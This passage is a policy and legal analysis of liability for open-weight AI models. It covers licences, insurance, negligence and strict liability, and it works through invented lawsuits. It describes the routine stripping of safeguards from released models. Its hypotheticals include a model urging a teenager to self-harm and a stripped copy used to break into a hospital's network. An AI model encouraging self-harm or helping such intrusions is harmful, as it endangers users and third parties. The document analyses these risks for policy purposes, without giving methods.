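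The supply is also much more concentrated than the number of copies suggests. Three accounts published 52% of the compressed copies that 10a Labs found, and 22 accounts produced 31% of the originals. *Uncensored AI in the Wild*, an earlier study by Sokhansanj, found that the most prolific 5% of producers had made 60% of the 8,608 models it covered. Compressed copies matter because they let people run models that would otherwise be too large for their computers. More than half the models in Sokhansanj's study came in a format meant for consumer hardware.

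Ease of installation seems to matter more than the number of models. 10a Labs found that new applications on GitHub multiplied from mid-2025, as Ollama, which installs a model with one command, matured. That was months before the automated tool increased the supply of stripped models. The Dolphin series alone powers 30% of the applications, mainly because Ollama offers it by default. Legal pressure on a few republishers, or on the hosts if the law makes them responsible, could therefore reach much of the supply that people use.

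That pressure would have less effect on copies already in circulation. One of the three busiest accounts, which had published 936 compressed copies, disappeared from Hugging Face after 10a Labs collected its data, but copies of its models remain available elsewhere. Lin and colleagues also found a third of the uncensored models from Hugging Face on five other platforms. Weidmann says he is preparing to keep his tool available in case hosts remove stripped models.

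So liability still has some deterrent effect after a wide release. It gives a business like Venice.ai a reason to be careful, and it might discourage an identifiable republisher with savings from handling the next dangerous model. It barely deters an anonymous hobbyist with $10,000, and that would be true even if his were the only copy.

### Making someone else pay

Holding the releaser liable, as Erdil's argument would suggest, puts the cost on someone who can usually pay. A releaser that expected to pay the full $1 million would spend $50,000 on a precaution that saved it $80,000. But it can take such a precaution only before release, and only if one exists.

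One possible precaution is to filter the training data, because a model that never learned something dangerous has less to reveal when someone strips its safeguards. Casper and colleagues describe a method that took less than 1% of the computing power used to train the model, although it also removed many harmless documents. In some experiments, filtering sharply reduced models' knowledge of topics related to biological weapons, but another team found its version ineffective on gpt-oss. Filtering works less well for narrow scientific topics, and it may not suit hacking, because attackers and defenders need much of the same knowledge. Where no precaution works, liability can only deter the company from releasing the model, and the public then loses the model's benefits.

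Compulsory insurance would leave liability with the modifier but make sure that someone could pay. An insurer covering the full $1 million would charge at least $100,000 without the precaution and $20,000 with it, so the modifier would again have reason to take the precaution. The precaution and the premium together would cost him $70,000, which he does not have, so he would not publish. Not publishing is the right result unless the copy is worth more than $70,000 to everyone else.

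Requiring modifiers to carry insurance depends on insurers being able to check what each modifier did. If an insurer charges every modifier the same premium, none of them gains anything by being careful. Someone also has to stop uninsured modifiers from releasing their models. Car insurance requirements can be enforced partly because number plates identify cars, whereas a modifier can open an account under a false name. A host could demand proof of insurance before accepting an upload, but people could then post the file on a host that didn't.

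A minimum-asset rule would allow people to publish modified models only if they had enough money to pay for the harm those models might cause. In the example, the minimum would have to be at least $500,000. This would shut out students, small laboratories and start-ups, who are among the main beneficiaries of open weights, even though many of them make harmless changes. Like an insurance requirement, the rule would be hard to enforce against people who publish under false names. A rule that applied only to businesses offering modified models to the public would be easier to enforce, and it would stop a company from running its riskiest service through a subsidiary with no money.

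### Punishing near misses

Weil proposes charging developers in advance for harms too large for any company to pay for. When a model causes a small harm that could easily have been a catastrophe, the court would add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose 100 smaller accidents of the same type precede each $1 trillion catastrophe. An extra $10 billion in each small case would make developers face the full expected cost, and the richest of them could pay it. If only two accidents came before the catastrophe, each award would have to be $500 billion. If none did, there would be no earlier case in which to award the damages, as Weil accepts.

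American law is a further obstacle to such awards. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the US Supreme Court said that few punitive awards much above nine times the victim's compensation would be constitutional. An extra $10 billion for a $1 million injury is 10,000 times the compensation. In other cases the court has let judges consider the harm that the defendant's conduct might have caused, and an award for a near miss would have to rely on those cases. Even if courts allowed such awards, they would make no difference to a modifier with $10,000, who cannot pay even the ordinary damages, so the remedy is useful only against releasers and other large companies.

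### Duties that apply before anyone is hurt

Regulators can act before anyone is injured. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) considers how Britain and the European Union might regulate those who modify other companies' models. One option is to require modifiers to test for new dangerous capabilities and report accidents. Modifiers are numerous and range from individuals to large corporations, so Williams and colleagues would limit such duties to those likely to raise the risk to an unacceptable level. Even these modifiers may not know enough about the original model to test it properly.

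Williams and colleagues also consider making the original developer guard against dangerous modifications, for example by limiting what others can change. A closed developer can do that to some extent through its API, but a developer that releases weights cannot, so its duty can cover only what it does before release. The lightest option is voluntary guidance or a clearer statement of how tort law applies to modifiers, but a clearer rule does not give modifiers the money to pay damages. Williams and colleagues recommend guidance and duties on the original developer, with targeted duties on modifiers held in reserve.

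European rules already put some duties on those who modify models, but Gomes (2026) points out in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that these duties apply only when the change is significant. Removing safeguards takes so little computing power that it falls below the threshold. Lowering the threshold would cover thousands of hobbyists, many of whom would be as hard for a regulator to identify as for a victim. A fine also deters someone who has only $10,000 no better than damages do. The duties would work best on businesses, which victims can already sue.

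Rules on the original release need to reach far fewer people than rules on modified copies. A regulator could require tests on a copy with its safeguards removed, since somebody is likely to remove them within days. It could also require the developer to give a small group access first and publish the weights only if nothing alarming turns up. Some companies have begun to take such precautions. Baptista and Chen reported in August 2026 that the Chinese company Z.ai had delayed an open release for safety reasons. A researcher at Concordia AI, a Beijing consultancy, said that as far as he knew, no Chinese lab had publicly done this before. Z.ai said it had added protections to the model, GLM-5.3, including monitoring and screening of risky requests, but users can switch these off once they have the weights. The delay can therefore make the eventual release safer only through what the company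 learns or changes in the model itself.

Gomes objects that restrictions may push people towards smuggled hardware and unsupervised services abroad. Much of his evidence concerns chips, including a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia processors. It shows that people evade controls on existing hardware, but it is weaker evidence about a model that its developer never publishes, because outsiders have nothing to copy unless they steal the model or another company releases one as good. His other objection is harder to answer. Most countries lack the computing power to train an advanced model, and a download is often their only way to have one that no foreign company can switch off.

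## What a licence disclaimer can and cannot exclude

If a victim sues whoever released a model's weights, the defence will probably start with the licence, which sets out what users may do with the weights. Nearly every licence disclaims liability to the user. But the disclaimer is an agreement between the releaser and the user, and many of the people a model could hurt have not agreed to it.

### What the licences contain

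The MIT licence is a few short paragraphs written for ordinary software. It lets anyone use, change and sell the work, which comes "as is", and says the authors accept no liability in contract, tort or otherwise. Apache 2.0 is longer but has much the same effect. Its limit on liability covers only damages owed "to You", the user, and makes an exception where the law requires a company to pay, for instance for deliberate or grossly negligent acts. Both licences are popular with AI companies. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found Apache 2.0 on 223 of the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face and MIT on another 63.

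Other companies write their own licences. NVIDIA (2026) took most of Apache's wording for its Open Model Agreement and added an indemnity, a promise by users to cover what the company owes if anyone else sues over their use of the model. Meta's Llama licence contains a nearly identical promise and a use policy that lists banned uses. *Open-Access AI* (Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma, 2024) notes that companies with more than 700 million monthly users also needed Meta's permission to use Llama 3.2.

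The Chinese company Moonshot AI (2025) kept the MIT disclaimer for its Kimi K2 model. Willison (2026), in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3*, notes that the K2 licence added only a paragraph requiring very large businesses to display the model's name. For Kimi K3, which followed in July 2026, Moonshot AI extended the disclaimer to "any output and results" from the model. The K3 licence requires no indemnity from users, and it imposes a general duty to obey the law instead of listing banned uses.

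Amazon set stricter terms for Ergo, which it released on December 1, 2026. According to KIberblick's *Amazon Ergo* (2026), an article on a German AI site, users may not commit fraud, attack other people's systems or deliberately bypass the model's safeguards. Businesses that use Ergo for decisions about credit, medicine, employment or law must test it, keep a human in charge and inform the end users. Anyone who builds something that European law classes as high-risk, such as software for screening job applicants, does so at their own risk.

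| Licence | Liability the releaser excludes | Indemnity from users | Banned uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| MIT | All claims | None | None |
| Apache 2.0 | Claims by users, as far as the law allows | Only from those who offer their own warranty when passing on copies | None |
| NVIDIA 2026 | Claims by users, as far as the law allows | For any claim by others over the user's use | None, apart from export and sanctions law |
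| Llama 4 | Lost profits and indirect losses | For any claim by others over the user's use | A long list |
| Kimi K3 | All claims, including over output | None | Anything illegal |

### One accident, four claims

Suppose the owner of a small swimming pool downloads an open-weight model and asks it how to treat the water. The model tells him to mix two chemicals that together give off chlorine gas, and he does. His hospital bill comes to $40,000, and a swimmer's lung damage costs another $200,000. The city closes the pool for a month, which costs the owner $60,000 in takings and the café next door $15,000 in trade. The company that released the model was careless, because it published the weights without a warning even though the model had given similar advice in the company's own tests.

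The swimmer never saw the licence, and a contract binds only the people who agree to it. Even the MIT disclaimer, which covers "any claim", is therefore no defence to her claim, though she still has to prove negligence. The disclaimer would also be no defence to a claim by a lifeguard who worked for the owner but had not personally accepted the terms.

The café has not agreed to anything either, but its claim will probably fail. Under the economic-loss rule, American courts usually refuse to award damages for negligence when the claimant has lost only money, without injury or property damage. One reason is that a single accident can cause financial loss to an almost unlimited number of people. When the parties have a contract with each other, another reason is that they could have agreed in advance who would bear the loss, so courts hold them to whatever they agreed.

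This second reason has done much to protect software companies. Choi (2025) recounts in *Tainted Source Code* that courts since the mid-1990s have mostly left losses from faulty software to contract law, especially when nobody was physically hurt. Software licences exclude nearly all liability, so contract law gives the customer little or nothing. The pool owner therefore has to overcome the disclaimer to recover for either his injuries or his lost takings, and for the lost takings he must also overcome the economic-loss rule.

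| Claim | Amount | Does the disclaimer apply? | Does the economic-loss rule apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer's injury | $200,000 | No | No |
| Owner's injury | $40,000 | Depends on the state and on how careless the releaser was | No |
| Owner's lost takings | $60,000 | Usually | Usually |
| Café's lost trade | $15,000 | No | Usually |

The four claims add up to $315,000. The disclaimer covers $100,000 of that, but $60,000 of the covered amount would probably fail even without it. So the disclaimer probably affects only one claim, the $40,000 for the owner's injuries.

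States differ on the economic-loss rule. Florida's highest court confined it to products liability cases in 2013. In *Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), Pennsylvania's highest court allowed employees of a medical centre to sue for purely financial losses after criminals stole their personal data from its computers and filed false tax returns in their names. That ruling helps victims of AI-assisted fraud in Pennsylvania, because most of them lose only money. In a stricter state, someone who lost their savings to a scammer might have no claim against the model's developer, however careless the developer was. But developers of closed models can rely on the same rule, so the rule gives a company no reason to publish its weights.

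### When the disclaimer fails against the user

Whether the owner can recover his $40,000 depends first on where he lives. Many American states enforce clear waivers of claims for ordinary negligence, such as those used by gyms and ski resorts, even when someone is hurt. Others do not, including Louisiana, whose civil code voids any clause that excludes liability for physical injury in advance, and Virginia, whose courts have long refused to enforce such clauses. In Britain a business cannot exclude liability for death or injury caused by its own negligence. The European Union's product liability rules allow no exclusion where they apply.

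Whether a disclaimer works also depends on the kind of claim. In most states, a business that sells a defective new product cannot use a disclaimer to avoid liability to a buyer the product injures. If courts treated an open-weight model as such a product, a disclaimer in its licence would not bar an injured user's claim. The developer will argue that this rule does not apply because it did not sell the model.

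Most states that enforce waivers still refuse to apply them to gross negligence, an extreme lack of care. California's highest court took this position in *City of Santa Barbara v. Superior Court* (2007), after a girl with developmental disabilities drowned at a city summer camp. The pool owner could argue that it was grossly negligent to publish a model that had repeatedly given deadly advice in testing. A single odd answer among thousands of tests would probably not be enough.

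The owner could also argue that the disclaimer is unconscionable, meaning so one-sided, and so forced on him, that no court should enforce it. This argument rarely works against software companies, and it would be especially hard to make here because he paid nothing and had hundreds of other models to choose from.

Consumer law helps him little more. The Uniform Commercial Code, which nearly every state has adopted for sales of goods, presumes that it is unconscionable for a seller to exclude damages for injuries from consumer goods. But the owner was running a business and did not buy the model, and courts disagree about whether software counts as goods. A family that had paid for the software would have a better argument. The releaser therefore gains some legal benefit from giving the model away, but only against its own users.

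All of this assumes that the owner accepted the terms. Chae and colleagues explain that MIT and Apache are one-sided permissions, which take effect whether or not the user agrees to them. Restrictions that go beyond copyright usually need the user's consent, and American courts have been sceptical of terms behind a link the user had no reason to notice. The same objection can apply to a waiver, since an owner who installed the model with a single command may never have seen a licence. He may not have needed one either, because copyright protects human authorship and courts have not decided whether it covers weights. If it does not, the releaser cannot easily argue that he accepted the licence's terms by using the model, since he did not need the licence to use it.

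Modified copies may also lack the disclaimer. The MIT licence requires anyone who passes on the work to include the notice, but a careless or malicious modifier may leave it out, and a person who downloads that copy cannot agree to the missing terms. A closed developer can avoid this problem by making each customer open an account and click to accept its conditions.

### What an indemnity is worth

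If the swimmer wins $200,000 from the releaser, and the licence is like NVIDIA's, the releaser can ask the pool owner to reimburse it. The swimmer keeps her money either way. If the owner has $150,000, the releaser could in theory recover three quarters of what it paid, but the owner has a good defence. Delaware law governs the NVIDIA agreement, and Delaware courts will make someone pay for another party's negligence only if the contract is unmistakably clear about it. The NVIDIA agreement mentions negligence in its limit on liability but not in its indemnity, so the releaser might have to bear the cost of a judgment based on its own negligence.

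A user's promise to indemnify the releaser is worth almost nothing if the user is unknown. Suppose the scammer who caused the $200,000 loss has $10,000, and there is a one in twenty chance of finding them. The indemnity is then worth $500 to the releaser on average, before legal fees.

Terms aimed at large companies are more useful. The licences for Kimi K3 and Ergo require a business that sells access to the model through an API to sign a separate contract once its revenue passes $20 million in twelve months. According to KIberblick, Amazon counts the revenue of the whole corporate group, so a conglomerate that sells model access on the side will soon exceed the limit. Amazon or Moonshot can then identify the business, charge it, make it carry insurance and get an indemnity from someone able to pay, which restores part of Erdil's chain of contracts.

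The contracts still leave out many users. A company of any size can use Ergo in its customer-support chat without signing anything further. Small hosting firms are also exempt, and criminals will not ask for a contract. A closed developer has an agreement with every customer, and usually has their name and payment card details. Contract terms therefore generally protect a company better when it keeps the weights to itself.

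### Whether banning misuse helps the releaser

Most of the popular open models come without a ban on particular uses. Chae and colleagues examined the model cards, the pages on which developers describe their models, of the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of January 11, 2026. They recorded each model's licence and use policy and searched the cards for words from a list based on the US government's categories of AI risk.

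| What came with the model | Models | Share of the 500 |
|---|---|---|
| A model card | 498 | 99.6% |
| A stated licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| A use policy | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is probably too high, because the list of words includes "environment", "availability" and "capabilities", which are common in technical writing. A card that only describes a model's capabilities could count as discussing chemical and nuclear weapons. The figure for use policies depends on what counts as having one. Alibaba has published a policy for its Qwen models, but Chae and colleagues left it out because neither the models' cards nor their licences mention it. Qwen accounts for 96 of the 500 models, and including them would raise the share with a policy to about 40%, though a user who reads only the card would still not know about Alibaba's rules.

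The Qwen policy also conflicts with Apache 2.0, the licence for most Qwen models. Apache 2.0 lets people use the work for any purpose, and Chae and colleagues think this permission would often override a separate list of banned uses. The conflict is hard to avoid because the standard definition of open source forbids restrictions on what people use a program for. Chae and colleagues propose a version of Apache with the use policy built in, and would have users acknowledge the safety information before downloading. This would also strengthen the releaser's disclaimer, since users could no longer say they had never seen the terms.

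Of the 106 models with a policy, 89 have it in their licence, where it is more likely to be binding, but it is still hard to enforce. Nobel and colleagues say that BadLlama, a copy of Llama with the safeguards removed, "plausibly violates" Meta's licence. Under Llama's terms, a violator loses the right to use the model, which matters little to an anonymous person who already has the file. Copies of Ergo without its safeguards were on Hugging Face by the day after its release, in breach of Amazon's rules.

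A ban can still help a releaser in court, particularly when the user is a business. Suppose the model's licence had required a qualified person to check any safety advice, and the pool owner ignored that requirement. A jury might then put 70% of the blame on him. In states where each party pays only its own share, the releaser would owe the swimmer $60,000 instead of $200,000. In other states, she could collect the full $200,000 from the releaser, which would then have to seek the owner's share from him.

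The swimmer's lawyer could use the same clause against the company. Negligence covers only harm of a kind that a careful company would have foreseen, and a company that banned a use had obviously thought of it. The ban adds little to the company's risk, though, because misuse would look foreseeable without it. Developers already test their models for dangerous abilities and often publish the results, and anyone in the business knows that people strip safeguards within days.

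A ban on misuse is weak evidence of care because it takes so little effort to write and criminals are certain to ignore it. A jury deciding whether the company took reasonable care will ask what else it could have done. Changes to the model are better evidence. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot cut hacking data before it released the model's weights in October 2026. Like a ban, this shows that the company foresaw misuse, but the change applies to every copy, including those whose users never read a licence.

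## Suing the company that released the weights

Two invented lawsuits can show what a company that releases weights might face in an American court. In the first, adapted from an example by Ramakrishnan, a company publishes a model's weights without properly testing whether the model encourages self-harm. A sixteen-year-old boy downloads the model and, without modifying it, talks to it every night for a month. The model urges him to hurt himself, and he does. His parents sue the company on his behalf for $300,000.

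In the second, a hobbyist strips the safeguards from the same model and posts the copy under a username. A criminal gang uses the copy to break into a hospital's network and lock its computers. Two patients miss urgent treatment and suffer lasting injuries. The patients can't find the hobbyist, and the gang is abroad, so they sue the company that released the original model for $5 million.

The licence disclaimer does little to protect the company in either case, since the patients never agreed to it and minors can usually cancel their contracts. The economic-loss rule does not help the company because the injuries are physical.

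### Whether a free model counts as a product

The parents would probably start with products liability, because they might not have to prove carelessness. They would cite *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025). Megan Garcia's fourteen-year-old son had killed himself after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, an app where users talk to invented characters. A federal judge in Florida declined to dismiss most of her case. The judge treated the app as a product for claims about its design, but not for claims about the ideas its characters expressed. Other courts do not have to follow the ruling, and no appeals court will review it because the parties agreed to settle in January 2026.

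Courts disagree about whether software is a product. Ramakrishnan notes that a Missouri appeals court called Lyft's ride-hailing app a product in 2025. A California judge had held in 2023 that social media platforms were not products, though she let negligence claims against them continue. *Garcia* also concerned an app that the company ran and could change at any time, whereas the teenager in the example has only a file of weights and free software to run it.

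Even if the weights are a product, products liability applies only if the company sold them or otherwise distributed them commercially. Under the Restatement, a summary of American tort law that courts often follow, giving a product away counts as commercial distribution if a business does it to promote some other commercial activity. Ramakrishnan thinks a release is arguably commercial if the company publishes the model to increase demand for something else it sells, such as chips or cloud computing, although he does not think the law is entirely clear. If the company has no such motive, he thinks products liability almost certainly does not apply.

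This distinction makes it hard for a company to avoid liability by releasing its weights. In the earlier worked example, a company opens its model only if R, its income from other products, is high enough. But a high R is evidence of a commercial motive. Releasers with nothing else to sell most clearly fall outside products liability, and most of them would have published their models anyway.

Courts could extend products liability to every release, whatever the motive. Ramakrishnan warns that this would make the wrong people liable, because products liability applies to everyone in the chain of distribution. A hobbyist who built the model into a free app would be liable for its defects along with the company that trained it.

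The parents would also have to show a defect. California's standard jury instructions favour them here, because once they prove that the model's design was a substantial factor in the injury, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers whether a safer design was feasible and what it would have cost. As a safer design, the parents could point to a model with further training against encouraging self-harm. But Ramakrishnan finds "design" an awkward word for what went wrong, because training finds a model's weights by trial and error. The company's real failure was in testing, which negligence addresses more directly.

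The patients have a weaker claim, because someone altered the model after the company released it. In *Robinson v. Reed-Prentice* (1980), a factory had cut a hole in the safety gate of a moulding machine, and a worker injured his hand. New York's highest court refused to hold the manufacturer liable, despite evidence that the manufacturer knew what the factory was doing. Some other states hold manufacturers responsible for foreseeable alterations.

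Some courts also judge whether a product is defective by what its users expect, a test that rarely helps injured bystanders. Victims of the 1995 Oklahoma City bombing sued a company that made the kind of fertiliser used in the bomb. A federal appeals court rejected their product claim because they could not show that the fertiliser was less safe than a farmer would expect. The gang's model also worked as its users expected.

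### Whether the releaser owes a duty of care

Negligence law applies whether or not the weights are a product, and regardless of why the company released them. The parents and the patients must each prove that the company owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, and that the breach caused their injuries.

The parents can easily show that the company owed a duty of care, because it created a foreseeable risk of physical harm to its model's users. This would be harder if the boy had suffered only severe distress, because negligence law rarely protects people from purely emotional or financial harm. Ramakrishnan would extend that protection to cases where a model does something that would be a crime or a deliberate wrong if a person did it, such as defrauding a customer.

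The patients' injuries resulted from a crime, and judges sometimes rule that a business has no duty to guard against other people's wrongdoing. Car dealers, for instance, do not have to check that their customers have driving licences. Judges can also reject a duty because of its consequences for society. In *Kuciemba v. Victory Woodworks* (2023), California's highest court held that employers had no duty to stop workers from carrying COVID-19 home to their families. The harm was foreseeable, but the court thought the potential liability too great. A releaser could argue that a duty to every possible victim of its model would create at least as much liability.

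The patients' best precedent is *United States v. Stevens* (2008). Robert Stevens, a photo editor at a Florida tabloid publisher, died in 2001 after someone mailed anthrax. His widow alleged that the anthrax came from a US Army laboratory with poor security. Florida's highest court held that a laboratory handling such material owes the public a duty to take reasonable care to prevent its theft and misuse. The court did not decide whether the laboratory had been careless.

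Publishing dangerous weights does more to give criminals access than failing to lock a laboratory door. But anthrax has few legitimate users, while a general-purpose model may have millions. Ramakrishnan reads decisions like *Stevens* as applying where misuse is highly foreseeable and the harm especially severe. The patients would have a reasonable argument if the company's own tests had shown that the model could break into hospital networks. If the gang had used the model only to correct spelling in its emails, a judge would probably dismiss the case.

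Once the patients have established a duty, the company cannot avoid liability merely by blaming the gang. Under the Restatement, a crime does not excuse a defendant whose conduct was careless because it made that kind of crime more likely. The hobbyist's involvement also doesn't relieve the company of responsibility if the company could foresee it. Stripped copies of a new model can appear within a day of its release.

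### What a careful releaser would do

The boy's parents could prove a breach by showing that the company ran too few tests for responses that encourage self-harm, or ignored the results. They can argue that the company should have tested more thoroughly than a closed developer would, because it cannot correct the copies people already have.

Ramakrishnan would make the family's case easier still. He proposes that when a model plainly malfunctions, for example by urging a child towards suicide, the jury should be free to infer that the company was careless, without further evidence of what it did wrong. Judges already allow this kind of inference when an accident would not normally happen without carelessness, but they have not yet adopted it as a general rule for AI models.

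The patients would point to different precautions, such as testing a copy of the model with the safeguards removed, which a careful company might have done. The lack of tamper-resistant safeguards would help their case less, because the company could reply that such safeguards would only have delayed the hobbyist.

A staged release is more promising. Suppose that publishing the model immediately would cause $10 million of expected harm. Giving hospitals and security firms access three months early to repair weaknesses in their systems would cost $2 million and reduce the expected harm to $4 million. A company that skips this step saves $2 million but adds $6 million in expected harm to others, so it is careless. Releasing the model after those three months is reasonable if the public gains $50 million from it. If the remaining expected harm were $80 million instead of $4 million, the careful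 choice would be to keep the weights private.

Weil doubts that a company can be found negligent for deciding to release a model. In a 2026 paper that Ramakrishnan disputes, he argues that courts ask whether someone took proper precautions during an activity, not whether they should have done it. On this view, a victim cannot show negligence if no known precaution could have prevented the model's behaviour.

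Ramakrishnan replies that courts sometimes condemn the activity itself. In *Lance v. Wyeth* (2014), Pennsylvania's highest court held that a drug company can be negligent if it sells a drug it knows, or should know, is too harmful for anyone to use. The case helps his argument in principle, but few open-weight models would be too harmful for anyone to use, and the hospital's own security staff might find this one useful. The patients would have a stronger case if they argued that the company released the model too early or too widely, rather than that nobody should ever have had it.

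AI Frontiers may overstate the danger that juries will judge companies that release weights by the practices common among closed developers. According to *Catastrophic Liability* (2025), American courts decide negligence by what is reasonable, which may differ from what is common. Voluntary guidance, such as the US government's AI Risk Management Framework, can also be evidence of reasonable care. A company could therefore argue that monitoring is irrelevant to an open release, but it could not excuse poor testing by showing that others who release weights test just as poorly.

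Some scholars would hold AI developers to a professional standard, as courts do with doctors. According to a Jotwell review of earlier work by Choi, the profession would then set the standard, whereas under ordinary negligence the jury decides. That would give a company releasing weights more certainty if its profession had agreed how to test a model before release. At present, companies' practices vary too much for the standard to settle many cases.

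Negligence law also gives companies a reason not to test their models for dangers. Test results can prove that a company knew of a danger and expose it to punitive damages. Ramakrishnan notes that the threat of regulatory action often pushes makers of cars and chemicals to test for risks and disclose them, and that AI developers face no comparable regime. A company that finds a danger and releases the weights anyway will look worse in court than one that ran no tests, though the latter might still look careless.

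### Whether carelessness caused the harm

The parents have to show that the model's encouragement led to their son's injury and that better testing would have prevented it. The company will probably look for signs that he was already ill, as OpenAI did in its response to one such lawsuit. It may also argue that tests would not have revealed the problem, or that he would have found the same encouragement elsewhere.

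Courts sometimes relax the rules for victims in this position. When a company fails to give a warning, for example, many courts presume that the victim would have heeded it. In *Zuchowicz v. United States* (1998), a woman developed a fatal lung disease after doctors at a naval hospital prescribed twice the maximum dose of a drug. Nobody could be sure that the overdose, rather than the drug itself, had caused the disease. The appeals court allowed the claim because the dose limit existed to prevent harmful side effects, and one had followed. The parents could argue that testing for encouragement of self-harm exists to prevent injuries like their son's.

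The patients' hardest problem is that the gang might have used another model. If the court thinks the attack would more likely than not have succeeded anyway, the patients recover nothing. If the court puts that chance at 40%, they can recover the full $5 million. Courts make an exception when two causes were each enough to do the damage, as when two fires merge and burn down a house, but the gang used only one model.

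A company therefore has a strong defence if people can already download models that are just as capable as its own. The first company to release a model with a dangerous new ability lacks that defence. It cannot rely on a rival's model that appeared two months after the attack, because without its own release these patients would have received treatment on the day they needed it. Liability would then fall most heavily on companies that release new abilities first, and companies that wait would owe little.

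The patients must also prove which model the gang used, which is harder after an open release because the developer has no record of requests. Ramakrishnan recognises that this gives a company a perverse reason to choose the riskier form of release. He thinks negligence law partly offsets this incentive, because a jury is more likely to find a company careless if it chose open release without good reason. But a jury will consider that question only if the patients can identify the model.

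### The case for strict liability

Weil favors strict liability, under which neither set of plaintiffs would have to prove carelessness. In *Liability for AI Harms*, an interview on the AI podcast The Cognitive Revolution, he argues that liability law may be the best tool for shaping developers' decisions. Strict liability would also make a company consider dangers that no test can yet detect, since it would have to pay for those harms too.

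Ramakrishnan objects that a general rule of strict liability would make developers pay for misuse they could not have foreseen. He imagines a model that teaches programming so well that a beginner learns enough to steal from a cryptocurrency wallet. The developer did nothing wrong but would owe the victim damages under that rule. A general-purpose model has too many uses for its developer to anticipate every crime it might assist.

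Harm from modified versions of an open-weight model is hard to insure against, because the company that released the weights doesn't know who will modify the model or how. California's highest court considered a similar problem in *O'Neil v. Crane* (2012), when it refused to hold valve and pump manufacturers liable for asbestos in parts that other companies had made. One reason was that a manufacturer could hardly insure against unknown hazards in every product used with its own.

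Ramakrishnan's broader objection, that developers do not capture all the benefits of their models, applies even to single answers. Suppose a user asks how much of a common medicine is safe to take. Most people who ask need the answer, but a few may use it to harm themselves. If the developer must pay whenever that happens, it has a reason to make the model refuse. People can remove refusals from a model once they have its weights, so a developer planning to release them would instead have to leave the knowledge out of the model or keep the weights private.

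Defenders of strict liability propose subsidising useful AI to make up for this. Ramakrishnan replies that a general subsidy would not stop a developer from blocking a particular answer, since blocking it would still save money. The government would have to reward the right capabilities in the right circumstances, and he doubts it could.

A later instalment of Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work* observes that American innovation often occurs where the law limits liability, as with COVID vaccines, rocket launches and social media. The pattern fits Ramakrishnan's concern, but it doesn't show that limited liability caused the innovation. Legislators may have protected those industries because they already seemed valuable.

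A narrower version would apply strict liability only to abnormally dangerous capabilities, such as designing new pathogens. It would not cover a programming teacher, but courts have generally imposed strict liability on people who carry out a dangerous activity rather than on those who supply the means. Courts also hesitate to call an activity abnormal once it is common, and dangerous capabilities may soon be common. Legislatures could change both rules, but they would still have to decide, for example, whether finding software flaws is abnormally dangerous when the same ability helps a hospital protect its network.

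Strict liability also works badly when the possible harm exceeds everything the company owns. Ramakrishnan gives the example of a company with $5 billion that might cause $200 billion of harm. It can choose one of three safety programmes or do nothing. The table shows the total cost of each choice to society and to the company, if it is strictly liable but can lose no more than its $5 billion.

| Safety programme | Price | Chance of catastrophe | Total expected cost to society | Total expected cost to the company |
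|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $4 billion | $100 million |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $2.01 billion | $60 million |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $1.05 billion | $75 million |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $400 million | $205 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but the basic one is best for the company. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence gives the company a significant incentive to adopt the better programmes, because care can free it from liability. On these figures, this holds for the advanced programme. If the court requires that programme, the company can spend $50 million on it and owe nothing, which is less than the $60 million total for the basic one. But if the court requires the comprehensive programme, the company does better to buy the basic one and risk bankruptcy. Damages alone would not change that choice, though fear of losing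 customers or having its executives punished might.

### Whether liability should stop at the application

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google's deep-learning research team, thinks the law should leave base models alone. In a June 2024 post on X, he distinguished a technology, such as an electric motor, from an application that uses it to meet a particular need, such as a blender or a guided bomb. If the law held motor makers responsible for every harmful use, he argued, they would stop making motors or make them too small to be useful.

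The law on component parts gives Ng some support, as the case of the valve makers in *O'Neil* shows. Ramakrishnan also accepts that a developer should not automatically pay when someone else adapts its model badly. In his example, a university that carelessly fine-tunes a model to diagnose rare diseases may be liable to a patient it misdiagnoses, but the original developer should not be, unless it had reason to expect carelessness. He nevertheless calls complete protection for developers indefensible.

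The teenager's case shows why, because he talked to the model exactly as the company released it, with no application developer in between. A court could say that a model trained to hold conversations is already an application, but then Ng's rule would no longer protect many of the open-weight models people use.

Another argument is that liability should fall on whoever controls how the model is used. A deployer can monitor its users and withdraw the model from its service, and liability for harm it could have prevented gives it a reason to do so. Under this rule, the company that released the weights would also have some certainty that its responsibility ended at publication.

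The releaser had complete control until it published the weights, and it chose to give that control up. The law already holds people responsible for such choices. Someone who lends a car to a visibly drunk friend can be liable if the friend crashes. The comparison is imperfect because the lender knows the friend is drunk, while the releaser knows only that some of its many users will be criminals. Still, if only whoever had control at the time of the harm could be liable, a company could avoid liability by giving up control. Negligence law prevents this because courts judge the releaser on what it did while it had control and the deployer on what it did afterwards.

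### Gifts of food, blood and code

Many people assume that someone who gives software away should not be liable for its faults. Choi cites a review of legal scholarship that found no article that favoured including open-source developers in a software liability regime. The White House's 2023 cybersecurity strategy also said that responsibility should not fall on the open-source developer of a component in a commercial product.

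In his paper on AI, Choi traces the same idea to charitable immunity. Massachusetts adopted the doctrine in 1876, and by 1938 about forty states protected charities from lawsuits. Courts began to abandon it in the 1940s. In an influential 1942 decision, a court in Washington, DC, asked why a charitable institution should escape liability when a charitable individual would not. Insurance had also become easier to buy, so a lawsuit was less likely to ruin a hospital or a church.

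Legislatures feared that liability would discourage food donors, and by the late 1980s all fifty states had passed laws to protect them. In 1996 Congress passed a law that shields people who donate apparently wholesome food in good faith, unless they commit gross negligence or intentional misconduct. Walmart had reportedly refused to donate food for fear of lawsuits, although a 2006 review found no documented case against a food donor, before or after the 1996 law. A supporter of open models could take this history as some evidence that uncertain liability might discourage model releases too, even without a record of lawsuits.

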